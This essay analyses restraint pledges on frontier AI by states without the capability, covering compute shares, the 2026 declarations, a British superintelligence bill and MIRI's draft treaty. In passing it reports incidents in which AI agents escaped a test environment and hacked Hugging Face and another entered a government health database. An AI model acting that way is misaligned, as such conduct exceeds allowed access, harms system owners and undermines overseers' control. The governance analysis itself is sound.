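# Restraint pledges from states that cannot yet build frontier AI

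## What a state gives up when it renounces AI it cannot build

A restraint pledge is a state's promise not to develop a capability. States have made such promises about nuclear weapons and missiles that destroy satellites, and in 2025 and 2026 diplomats and researchers turned to artificial intelligence. The capability in question for AI is the frontier model, a model at or near the most capable in the world at the time. A pledge differs from a call on others to show restraint, but a single declaration can contain both, so readers of the call on frontier AI that heads of government issued in September 2026 need to distinguish them.

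Most states could not train a frontier model if they tried. Suppose a government has few AI chips, hardly any researchers who have trained such models, and neither the spare gigawatt of electricity nor the tens of billions of dollars it would need. If it promises never to train one, nothing changes immediately, so the promise may be empty. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, raised the same doubt about members that had no bomb programme to give up. If such promises have value, it must come from restraining what the state might be able to do in ten years, or from how the states that already have the capability respond.

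### What a frontier training run needs

Developers train a model by passing an enormous quantity of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Training uses many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Analysts compare stocks of different chips by converting them into equivalents of one chip, the Nvidia H100. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. Sites this large draw nearly a gigawatt of power, roughly as much as a million American homes.

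The cost of building frontier AI depends heavily on what one counts. The most expensive single training run so far cost some hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023, according to estimates that Poleg charts from Epoch's data in *The price of the frontier*. Many governments could afford that, but they would also have to pay for the research that leads up to the final run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, of which only some $500 million went on the runs that produced released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Spending has risen greatly since then. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, some of it to serve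 customers, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, which also puts the upfront cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion.

A government could in principle develop AI on rented hardware, as OpenAI and Anthropic do almost entirely (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026), though it would then depend on the hardware's owner. Skilled staff are harder to obtain. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) observes that Meta had abundant chips and data but still appears to have struggled to reach the frontier, in part because it lacked a critical mass of leading researchers.

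Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The American share is still growing and reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China's share is closer to 18 per cent by number of chips, but its chips are weaker. Any figure for China has a wide margin of error, because Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025.

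Everyone else has little compute. The six G7 members other than the United States had a combined 79,000 H100-equivalents in an October 2025 count of known clusters, which Abecassis and colleagues reproduce. Colossus 2 alone now has about nineteen times that.

Governments own little of the world's AI computing power. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. A state's pledge not to train a frontier model is therefore mostly a promise about what it will license, fund and supply with electricity, rather than about what its own ministries will do.

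### Which states could do it

The United States and China train frontier models, though China's place is open to some argument. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The best model with openly published weights, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, is six or seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. For questions about restraint, it makes sense to count China as a frontier state, because a pause among American developers would soon erase a half-year lag.

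The next group is states that might train a frontier model within a few years, usually taken to be South Korea, France and the United Kingdom. *The AI Weekly* (2026), the bank MUFG's digest of Epoch's data, counts nine notable new language models from South Korea in 2024–25, third behind the United States with 104 and China with 62. France has Mistral, whose models perform somewhat below the frontier but cost much less. Britain produced DeepMind but let Google, now one of the five largest users of AI computing power, buy it in 2014, which the London think tank Chatham House calls a major strategic loss. A British pledge would immediately raise the awkward question of whether it covers an American company's researchers in London.

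This middle class may be empty. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) holds that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities individually, and Abecassis and colleagues argue that no such state could sustain a frontier programme alone without something like a war economy. If they are right, France would give up no more national capability by signing a restraint pledge than Kenya would.

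Z.ai's history gives some reason to doubt it. The company spent only $216 million on outside computing for research and development in the year to mid-2025, by Denain and Wu's figures, and a little over a year later it had the model just described. A firm behind the frontier can skip experiments that the leaders have already run. This evidence is only suggestive, because Z.ai's budget has presumably grown, the company could draw on China's large pool of engineers, and Denain and Wu found that its split between experiments and final runs did not fit the theory that followers save on experiments. Still, building near the frontier may cost far less than building at it, so what a state gives up depends a good deal on which of the two its pledge forbids.

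Every other state is a non-frontier state, meaning it has no realistic prospect of training a frontier model on its own within about five years. Kenya, Uruguay and New Zealand are clear cases. Talent alone is not enough to take a country out of this group. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers per head in the world, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, but neither has nearly enough chips to train a frontier model.

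### Three routes to later capability

A future entrant is a state that lacks a capability when it makes a pledge but could acquire it later. A state might acquire an AI capability in three ways.

A state that waits for costs to fall will eventually be able to afford to build the frontier model of 2026 itself, but by then that model will be far behind the frontier. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found across five benchmarks that the cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on chips buys 49 per cent more performance each year, so a training run of fixed size should become about seven times cheaper in five years even without better training methods. But developers have multiplied the computing power in their largest runs by five every year since 2020, and the cost of those runs has risen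 3.5-fold a year.

When a pledge begins to bind depends on its wording. A promise never to build a model above a fixed level of capability would bind many states within a few years, but a promise never to build one at the frontier of the day might never bind them unless the frontier stopped moving. That could happen if the leaders agreed to halt or ran short of electricity or money. If the cost of a training run rose 3.5-fold a year, a $500 million run would become one of more than $250 billion in five years. Once the frontier stopped, latecomers would close the gap. A pause among the leading states, which many advocates of restraint want, would therefore turn non-frontier states into future entrants, and their pledges would start to matter.

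Hardware is the other obstacle to building alone. A single foundry in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips, as Stanford HAI notes, and American export rules affect who may buy them. A rich state could build a gigawatt data center in about two years if it had permission to buy the chips, but its money would not help much without that permission.

The second route is hosting. According to Chatham House, the United Arab Emirates became the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data-centre venture, and traded hopes of full technological independence for access to American models and investment. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a supercomputer's location does not determine who runs work on it, since many customers connect remotely. The host gets jurisdiction over the building, some engineers with relevant experience and a bargaining position, while the tenant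 keeps the models and the people who know how to train them. The host is still some distance from having a training programme, but much closer than a state with no data centres. It would also give up more by making a pledge, because promising to allow no frontier training on its territory might mean turning away paying tenants.

The third route is to pool resources. Abecassis and colleagues, a group of 29 that includes researchers from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, propose a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI talent, data and computing power but too little scale to sustain frontier development alone. They argue that the cost of running a model grows with the number of users but the cost of training it does not, so ten countries that split the training bill would each pay about a tenth of it for the same model. They point to Germany's Jupiter supercomputer,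 with 24,000 graphics processors, and to five planned European "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. They also count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as working in or coming from countries other than the United States and China. That count is generous, because it includes people who moved to California and would have to be persuaded to return.

The figures have become less favourable to the proposal since November 2025. The group projected that hardware for the leading cluster would cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028, but warned that the method was unreliable. Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion for a gigawatt site includes the building and power equipment, but servers make up about 60 per cent of the lifetime cost. Hardware for the largest sites therefore probably already costs as much as the group projected for 2028. Five gigafactories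 with 100,000 chips each would together have a third of Colossus 2's capacity if each chip were an H100. Newer chips would provide more capacity, but Europe would have to buy most of them from American companies.

Governments have nonetheless begun to pool resources. European countries have agreed to set up a joint laboratory for frontier models, the European Future AI Lab, which is planned to start in the second quarter of 2027 with initial funding of over €1 billion (Telecompaper, *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*). That funding is roughly a tenth of what Anthropic spent on computing in one quarter. Canada is to join the European supercomputer programme (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*).

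Others think that such efforts cannot succeed. An essay from Forethought, a research group, advises middle powers against frontier development because catching up with the United States seems very hard. It recommends that they bargain for access instead, offering chip-making equipment, sites for data centres and diplomatic support. Chatham House states that the EU "will not become a frontier AI leader", though it thinks pooling can secure some autonomy. The spending figures favour the sceptics as long as the frontier keeps advancing at its present pace. A pooled project looks much more plausible if that pace slows, or if a system six months behind the frontier is good enough.

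A state that pledges restraint gives up the option of building frontier AI later, and the value of that option varies greatly. For Uruguay acting alone, it is close to zero. For Germany or Canada, it could include a seat in a joint project that would otherwise go ahead, if the pledge covers joint projects. A pledge that forbids only national training runs would leave open the most likely route to frontier AI.

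### How to judge such a promise

Two terms help in judging these promises. Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make or break without consequence. A job applicant who writes "hard-working" on a form offers only cheap talk, since a lazy applicant can write the same words. A costly signal is an act that would demand too great a sacrifice from a state without the stated intention. A used-car dealer sends one by offering a three-year guarantee, because a dealer with bad cars would go broke on the repairs. A pledge that requires no sacrifice to sign may still be more than cheap talk if breaking it later would hurt the state, for instance because inspectors would notice or some benefit would stop.

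A selection effect occurs when the states that join a treaty are those that would have complied without it. Members of a running club, for example, are fitter than their neighbours largely because fit people join running clubs. A constraining effect is a change in a state's conduct that the treaty itself causes, as when a club member who would have stayed at home goes running because the others are waiting. Counting the states that kept their word cannot separate the two effects. That requires judging what each state would have done without the treaty, and a state that lacked the means to build frontier AI would most likely have built none, at least at first.

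Any argument about whether a pledge deserves payment has to start with three questions, whether the pledge covers bombs, missiles or AI models. Did the state give up anything when it made the pledge? Did the pledge change what the state did later? Did it change what anyone else did?

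## The 2026 declarations on frontier AI and what their signatories promised

Norway and Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September, the day before Donald Trump addressed the UN General Assembly. The office of Finland's president published the text, which is about a page long. It had 22 signatories at launch, from 20 countries and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). Besides Norway and Finland, the countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Other leaders could still sign after the launch.

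All 20 signatories are non-frontier states. The United States and China did not sign, and neither did South Korea, France or the United Kingdom, the three usually thought to have some chance of reaching the frontier within a few years. If states promise restraint most readily when they have nothing to give up, a promise of restraint should appear in what these 20 signed.

### What the September call asks, and of whom

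It does not appear. The leaders make three requests, each to a different audience.

The signatories ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory" testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. It is unclear who would make the testing mandatory, since a company cannot impose it on competitors and the signatories do not promise to pass laws requiring it. The most capable models come from American companies, with Chinese companies some months behind, so the request applies mainly to companies outside the signatories' own countries.

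The signatories ask governments, including their own, and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. But much of this is help that Kenya or Moldova would receive rather than give.

Finally, they ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and to "explore creating an international institution". This institution would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The text does not define the thresholds or propose any response to crossing one beyond convening states.

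To make a restraint pledge, a state must say what it will not do itself, for example "we will not license, fund or host the training of models above a given level". The United States made such a promise in 2022, when it committed not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests. The draft AI treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, would also limit what its own parties may do. The main verb in the September call is "call for", which requests action without committing the signatories to it. No party is made responsible for upholding the call's one broad principle, that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control.

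The signatories therefore keep every option they had. The Emirates can continue to host American data centres, and Canada and Germany could join a shared frontier project like the one Abecassis and colleagues propose without contradicting anything they signed.

### The Paris declaration

Emmanuel Macron hosted the next round on 9 November, at a meeting in the Élysée Palace that most participants joined by video. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All but France had signed the September call. Four civil society groups and ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral.

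Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government posted the next morning, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the list but lacks one company, Sakana AI. It also includes "verification" among the urgent priorities, a word missing from the Canadian copy.

Because developers took part, the signatories could make promises about their own conduct. The wording varies in strength, and the choice between "commit" and "recognise" affects who has to do what.

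| Who | What they commit or agree to do | What they only recognise or acknowledge |
|---|---|---|
| All signatories | Set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models; publish non-sensitive results in a standard format; ensure compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or accept; share information about incidents | The value of better incident reporting, and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help |
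| Governments | Offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels | The need for laws that settle who answers for large-scale damage |
| Developers | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks; support independent evaluation where appropriate; install ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use; work on clear internal governance | The risk from people who strip the safeguards out of models; the importance of monitoring and internal testing |

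Companies take on the heaviest obligations. Whistleblower channels are the only firm commitment that governments make alone, and they will be little burden for Norway or Bahrain, which have no frontier laboratory. They would matter more in London, where Google DeepMind has its researchers.

The shutdown clause comes closest to restraint. A developer promises to be able to stop a model, even during training, but the text sets no level of danger at which it must. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes that the declaration has no shared risk limits and reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks it is too weak.

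Some of the obligations may also describe what the companies were already doing. The companies agree to support outside evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so one that already let evaluators in could sign without changing anything. Google and Meta did not sign, so the signatories may be the companies that already met the terms. The compliance clause has a similar weakness because it relies on the standards of "competent national authorities". For an American company, that probably means American authorities first, and they were not party to the declaration.

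### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior MPs that he would use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. So far this is a proposal, with no treaty text or signatories.

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The last is that the public should have confidence that AI is a force for good and is kept out of the hands of bad actors.

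Burnham read MPs part of a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, which Byrne (2026) reproduces in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. According to the institute, companies now use AI to build their next models and this appears to be speeding up development, but it is highly uncertain whether AI could eventually do the work with no people involved. Burnham called that prospect a dangerous tipping point, but none of his guardrails would expressly forbid a company, or Britain, from trying to reach it.

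Britain's institute will evaluate models for companies that want it, share its expertise with other countries, and publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The government has also put £500 million into a package that covers frontier AI testing and cyber defence. These commitments require more than signing a declaration, but a state could meet all of them while building frontier models as fast as it could. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in September that Britain should be a country that "develops, deploys, and benefits from the most advanced AI" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*).

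Unlike the earlier texts, the Compact is intended for the G20, which includes the United States and China. The G20 works by consensus, so Burnham cannot just recruit the states that are already willing. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a Politico report on 4 December, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles. Britain may have to choose between weakening the text and going ahead without the United States.

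### Pressure without the United States

In September, Trump had told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, and added, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in" (Xinhua dispatch in Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). The next day, France used its Security Council presidency to convene the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned there that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

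China took the opposite position at that meeting, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. This continued a split between the two powers that Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) had described in July. But China did not sign the September call when it launched, and it did not sign the Paris declaration. Supporting international rules also requires little sacrifice from the country in second place, since limits on the frontier would hold back the leader most. China's stance would be better evidence of restraint if China also offered to limit Chinese models.

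The two powers did reach a narrow deal on AI incidents, which the Center on International Cooperation counts among the main developments of that period. So the leading developer negotiated with its one close rival while rejecting wider schemes. A single case cannot prove much, but it fits the suspicion that a state is listened to on frontier AI because it can build it.

Seven weeks after Trump's speech, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed commitments in Paris that the United States did not sign, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. A coalition can evidently get some commitments from the leading state's developers even when that state does not join. It is harder to say how much the companies gave up, given the escape clauses, or whether diplomacy persuaded them to sign. The companies had their own reasons to appear careful after two incidents involving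 OpenAI's agents. In July, a swarm of them had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that another had got into a government health statistics database.

The same incidents make it hard to tell whether the declarations changed the agenda. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the general debate, up from five statements four years earlier, and the Paris text cites the September call as part of its groundwork. The call probably helped draw in later signatories such as Japan, but governments that had just watched AI agents break into computer systems might well have gathered in Paris anyway.

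The signatories also have some unused leverage. The Netherlands, which signed both texts, is home to ASML, whose machines chipmakers need to produce the most advanced chips. The Emirates have sites and electricity that American companies want. Neither text makes access to these conditional on safety testing or on an American signature. A less public channel is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to which the Paris signatories give a role in making test results comparable. Britain chairs it and the United States is a member, as the Foreign Office minister Lord Wood pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence: International Cooperation* (2026), a written answer to Lord Goldsmith. Measuring a model does not restrain it, but Washington may be more willing to accept shared methods of measurement than anything labelled governance.

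Macron told the General Assembly that a global race to build frontier models was already under way and that France intended to take part. He wants every region to have its own computing power and language models, and to be able to audit those of others. This is consistent with the Paris declaration, which does not forbid competing. But an American negotiator could fairly ask what Washington would gain by slowing down if France, the host of the conference, planned to use the time to catch up. Calling on others to act does not address that concern. France could at least begin to address it by promising not to exploit an American pause.

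### The British bill to prohibit superintelligence

None of the governments named above has formally renounced frontier AI or superintelligence, and neither declaration refers to a state that has. The nearest thing to a domestic renunciation is the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the British Parliament on 8 September. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the bill with a parliamentary lawyer. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a domestic ban as a first step toward an international agreement.

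The published draft of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which may differ in detail from the version before Parliament, would make it an offence to try to develop superintelligence in Britain, or to recklessly risk doing so. It defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can overpower or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Individuals would face up to life in prison, and companies a fine of £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The ban would also bind the Crown, so the state could not develop superintelligence either.

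The British draft bill covers "precursors" as well as superintelligence itself, which nobody in Britain has. Without the rules on precursors, it would resemble a promise by Uruguay not to train a frontier model. Ministers would have to prescribe precautions against material improvements in a system's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology without meaningful human direction. Ignoring the precautions would be an offence. So would pursuing automated AI research in which systems shape the work and no person approves each main stage, with the same penalties as for building superintelligence. Designated suppliers of computing power would have to record who uses it and for what, and inspectors could enter premises and test models.

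These provisions could already burden developers in Britain. According to Narayan's statement to Parliament, the AI Security Institute found that the length of hacking tasks that frontier models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. A British developer would struggle to train a new frontier model that was no better at hacking than the last one. Foreign companies in London, including Google DeepMind, would also have to comply, because the draft applies wherever a substantial part of the technical or organisational work takes place in the United Kingdom. Google could move the work to California, since activity wholly abroad is exempt. Britain would then have made a real sacrifice that might not reduce the amount of dangerous AI in the world.

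To prevent that, the draft includes a duty to seek a worldwide ban, with inspections and measures to induce other countries to join. Ministers would have to convene or co-convene an international meeting in each half of the year. Sobel concedes in the PoliticsHome article *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that the bill may not deliver an agreement by itself.

Sobel's main argument is that no one knows how to control a superintelligence, so Britain could not use it as a weapon, and it would endanger the country that built it as much as any other. If he is right, Britain would lose nothing worth having by being the first to ban it. Someone who expects developers to solve the control problem will instead see a ban as leaving a decisive technology to the United States or China. Sobel's argument also weakens the bill as a signal, because giving up something that would only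 harm you is no great sacrifice. Other states could reasonably look to the precursor rules for proof that Britain meant it.

Some peers have made an argument more relevant to promises from states without the capability. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, one speaker took up Baroness Harding's comparison with the Warnock committee, whose 14-day rule limits how long researchers may grow human embryos. On this account, the committee set a global standard long before science made the practice possible. The rule is a good example of a limit that was easy to accept early, but the analogy is limited because no government expected embryo research to decide the balance of military power, as many expect AI to do.

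More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Burnham on 11 September to support the bill, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. They also asked him to use the G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. In the United States, which would give up far more under a ban, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced similar legislation that month. Their bill would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. In its commentary *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the law firm Pinsent Masons gives the American bill little chance in a Republican Congress and notes that private members' bills like Sobel's very rarely become law.

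The British government replied that the bill was not the right approach. In a written answer, Wood explained that existing regulators should instead deal with most AI systems at the point of use. That policy suits a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it does little about a model that becomes dangerous during training, before anyone uses it. But in a letter to the chair of a Commons committee on 23 September, Narayan kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". A week later, PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) described him as looking for a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism". The Manchester Compact gives the letter-writers half of what they asked for. Burnham will seek an international agreement through the G20, but without the domestic ban that would have shown other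 governments what Britain was prepared to give up.

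## What draft AI treaties would require of states with few chips

The declarations of 2026 left their signatories free to build any AI they could. Only researchers have drafted agreements that would take that freedom away. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. It was written by four staff members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They think developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe and that it could wipe out humanity, so they want governments to halt progress towards it, for decades if necessary. They concede that the political will does not yet exist.

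The United States and China would lead the coalition, but it is meant to include as many other states as possible, and most duties would apply to all members equally.

### What a member would give up on the day it joined

Members' main promise would be never to develop superintelligence or let anyone develop it on their territory. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Neither Kenya nor the United States has such an AI, so at first the promise would not require either of them to give anything up.

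The limits on training are tighter than they sound. The draft would ban any training run that takes more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 24 zeros). DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took three times as many. By the team's figures, 16 H100 chips would need two years to reach the limit. A thousand, which would cost only about $31 million at 2025 prices, would need about twelve days, and Colossus 2 would need eleven minutes.

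A ban with a low compute limit applies to many states that could never train a frontier model. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer could pass the limit in half a day if each of its 24,000 processors did the work of one H100, so Germany would lose something it can do now, though Moldova probably would not.

Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would stay legal, but the developer would first have to report its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing. Sixteen H100s can perform 10²² operations in about a week, so a university group in Montevideo planning a slightly larger run would need permission from both Washington and Beijing.

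Sixteen H100s is also the largest cluster that could stay outside the monitoring system. It is about the size of the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory, according to MIRI's *Summary*, and cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each member would have to find every larger cluster on its territory, bring it into a declared facility and submit a register of the chips. It would then have to update the register every 90 days and seek approval before moving any chips. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models.

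A state with no such clusters would have to do little beyond looking for them. The Emirates, which host American data centres, would have to accept constant checks on how the chips are used, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify.

The draft treaty would still place a heavy burden on the Netherlands, which has few AI chips. ASML would need the agreement of both the United States and China to sell its machines for making AI chips, even to another member. The draft would also restrict research into better ways of making AI chips, which is a large part of ASML's business.

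Limits on research would take effect immediately wherever there are researchers. They would cover methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, but not narrow applications such as medical diagnosis. Members could not assist prohibited research anywhere, whether by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. Each member would set up an agency to track people working in neighbouring fields, whom American and Chinese officials could interview. These limits would affect Switzerland and Singapore, which have the most AI researchers per head, sooner than many countries with more chips. Laboratories with little computing power also have a natural reason to specialise in using it more efficiently.

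Any member could request an inspection of a suspicious site. If the United States and China both agreed, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. Even a state with nothing to hide would lose some privacy and might find the inspections embarrassing.

The largest and least conspicuous concession may be accepting future amendments in advance. The United States and China would be the only initial members of the Executive Council, which could amend the agreement without anyone else's consent. Scher and colleagues already suggest that the limit of 16 chips might have to fall to 8. Other members could recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years, but by signing, a state such as Uruguay would commit itself to whatever the United States and China later agreed on. Members would also promise not to retaliate when another member took "measured"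 action, possibly including sabotage or an air strike, against a superintelligence project. In return, the two powers would pay the coalition's regular budget.

### Why MIRI wants small states inside

A country outside such a coalition can burden it without ever trying to build superintelligence. In a separate essay, MIRI points out that members would have to monitor every outsider. This work would be heaviest at the start, when there were many outsiders and few members to share it, and it could deter small countries with limited intelligence services from joining.

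States outside the agreement could also host research that members had banned at home. If an American company could quietly open a laboratory in an unmonitored country, China would have reason to doubt American compliance even if no company did. Researchers could emigrate too. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. A country with no AI programme could acquire much of the necessary expertise by admitting a few dozen researchers, though it would still need chips. Companies outside the agreement could also undercut those that had to pay for compliance, which would give the companies facing those costs a reason to lobby against joining.

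By these arguments, a small state's promise is valuable largely regardless of the state's own ambitions. Uruguay may never want to train a frontier model, but it controls what foreigners may do there.

MIRI proposes rewarding members with access to the coalition's supervised computing clusters for socially useful applications. Richer members would give poorer ones technical help and share their costs, and the founders would do much of the expensive early monitoring, so later members could join more cheaply. The essay does not estimate what any of this would cost. The draft's fifteen articles require the United States and China to fund the regular budget, but they do not otherwise oblige rich members to provide this support.

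The penalties for staying out are much more definite. Members would normally refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the equipment to make them. They would also need the coalition's authorisation to sell outsiders any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, a category that includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. MIRI adds import bans on outsiders' AI services, restrictions on raw materials for the AI supply chain, and sabotage of prohibited research.

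A threat to Kenya's supply of electronics could easily matter more to it than an offer of computing time. If Kenya signed because of the threat, its signature would be weak evidence of its intentions, but the inspections that came with the treaty could still constrain it.

### Whether control of chips makes a signature unnecessary

The coalition may not need a country's promise if it can cut that country off from chips. Some advocates of restraint aim for far fewer members. A July plan for a verified slowdown, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), recommends a deal between "all major world powers" rather than nearly all states.

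MIRI argues that partial adoption would work. So few companies make advanced AI chips and the machines used to produce them that a state outside the treaty could not easily replace its chips as they wore out. It might rent computing power from a member state, but inspectors would check what the chips were being used for.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that American controls on chips and hardware will not by themselves prevent China from developing advanced AI. This is a serious objection to a coalition without China, but it matters less to MIRI's plan, in which China is a founding member, because no small holdout has a chip industry like China's.

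Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a training run that needs 24,000 chips today would need about 100 in five years. They think intelligence services could probably locate a site with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Algorithm research in a state outside the treaty could therefore shrink a training project from one that satellites can see to one that fits in an office building.

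MIRI replies that a state with little computing power would need many years of research to offset the coalition's advantage. That seems right, since researchers need chips to test their ideas, and the leading laboratories were also at work during the fast progress of recent years. But a holdout's old chips might stay useful for longer than the essay implies, because chips become obsolete largely when better ones come out, and the draft treaty would restrict research on better ones.

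Controlling chips is a fairly good substitute for a small state's promise about hardware, but a poor one for its promise about research and people. Moldova's signature would add little beyond permission to inspect the country openly instead of spying, while Singapore's would bring a large pool of researchers under the rules.

### Chips in exchange for compliance

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a state unless it complied with the safeguards of a new international AI agency. The agreement is modelled on the NPT's rule that ties nuclear exports to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Only a handful of places would need to participate actively, because the supply chain runs through the United States, Taiwan,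 the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Other states would comply so that they could keep buying chips.

Belfield's proposal would require much less of a state with few chips than MIRI's draft would. The state would have to regulate frontier training, follow the agency's safeguards and keep track of its advanced chips. The existing rules that Belfield wants to build on apply to training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times MIRI's limit, and they require testing and disclosure rather than a halt. A compliant state could still train a frontier model, so joining would not amount to a restraint pledge. The state would give up the chance to become a "compute haven", using lax rules to attract developers as a tax haven attracts money.

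Belfield expects complaints that the agreement, like the NPT, would allow some states a dangerous capability and deny it to others. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many chips, might resent this most. The agreement would also reward smugglers and anyone who found ways to train models with fewer chips. Belfield thinks smuggling has been relatively small so far, but Epoch AI's estimates for China suggest it has been larger than that.

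Buyers also may not trust the supplier. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes an American rule that would have sorted every country into one of three groups. Close allies would have faced almost no restrictions, China, Russia and other arms-embargoed countries would have been unable to buy American AI chips at all, and a large middle group could have made most purchases but not the very largest. In May 2025, shortly before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration signalled that it planned to repeal it. A government that passes unpopular laws to earn access to chips needs some assurance that the next American president will honour the arrangement.

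### A coalition without the leaders

Amadori and co-authors propose a "middle powers" agreement in which states behind the frontier would form a coalition without waiting for the United States or China. The coalition would aim to stop anyone, including those two countries, from developing superintelligence. The argument is that these states can neither win the race nor halt it alone. Without a coalition, their best option may be to ally with a superpower and hope that it still respects their sovereignty after it wins.

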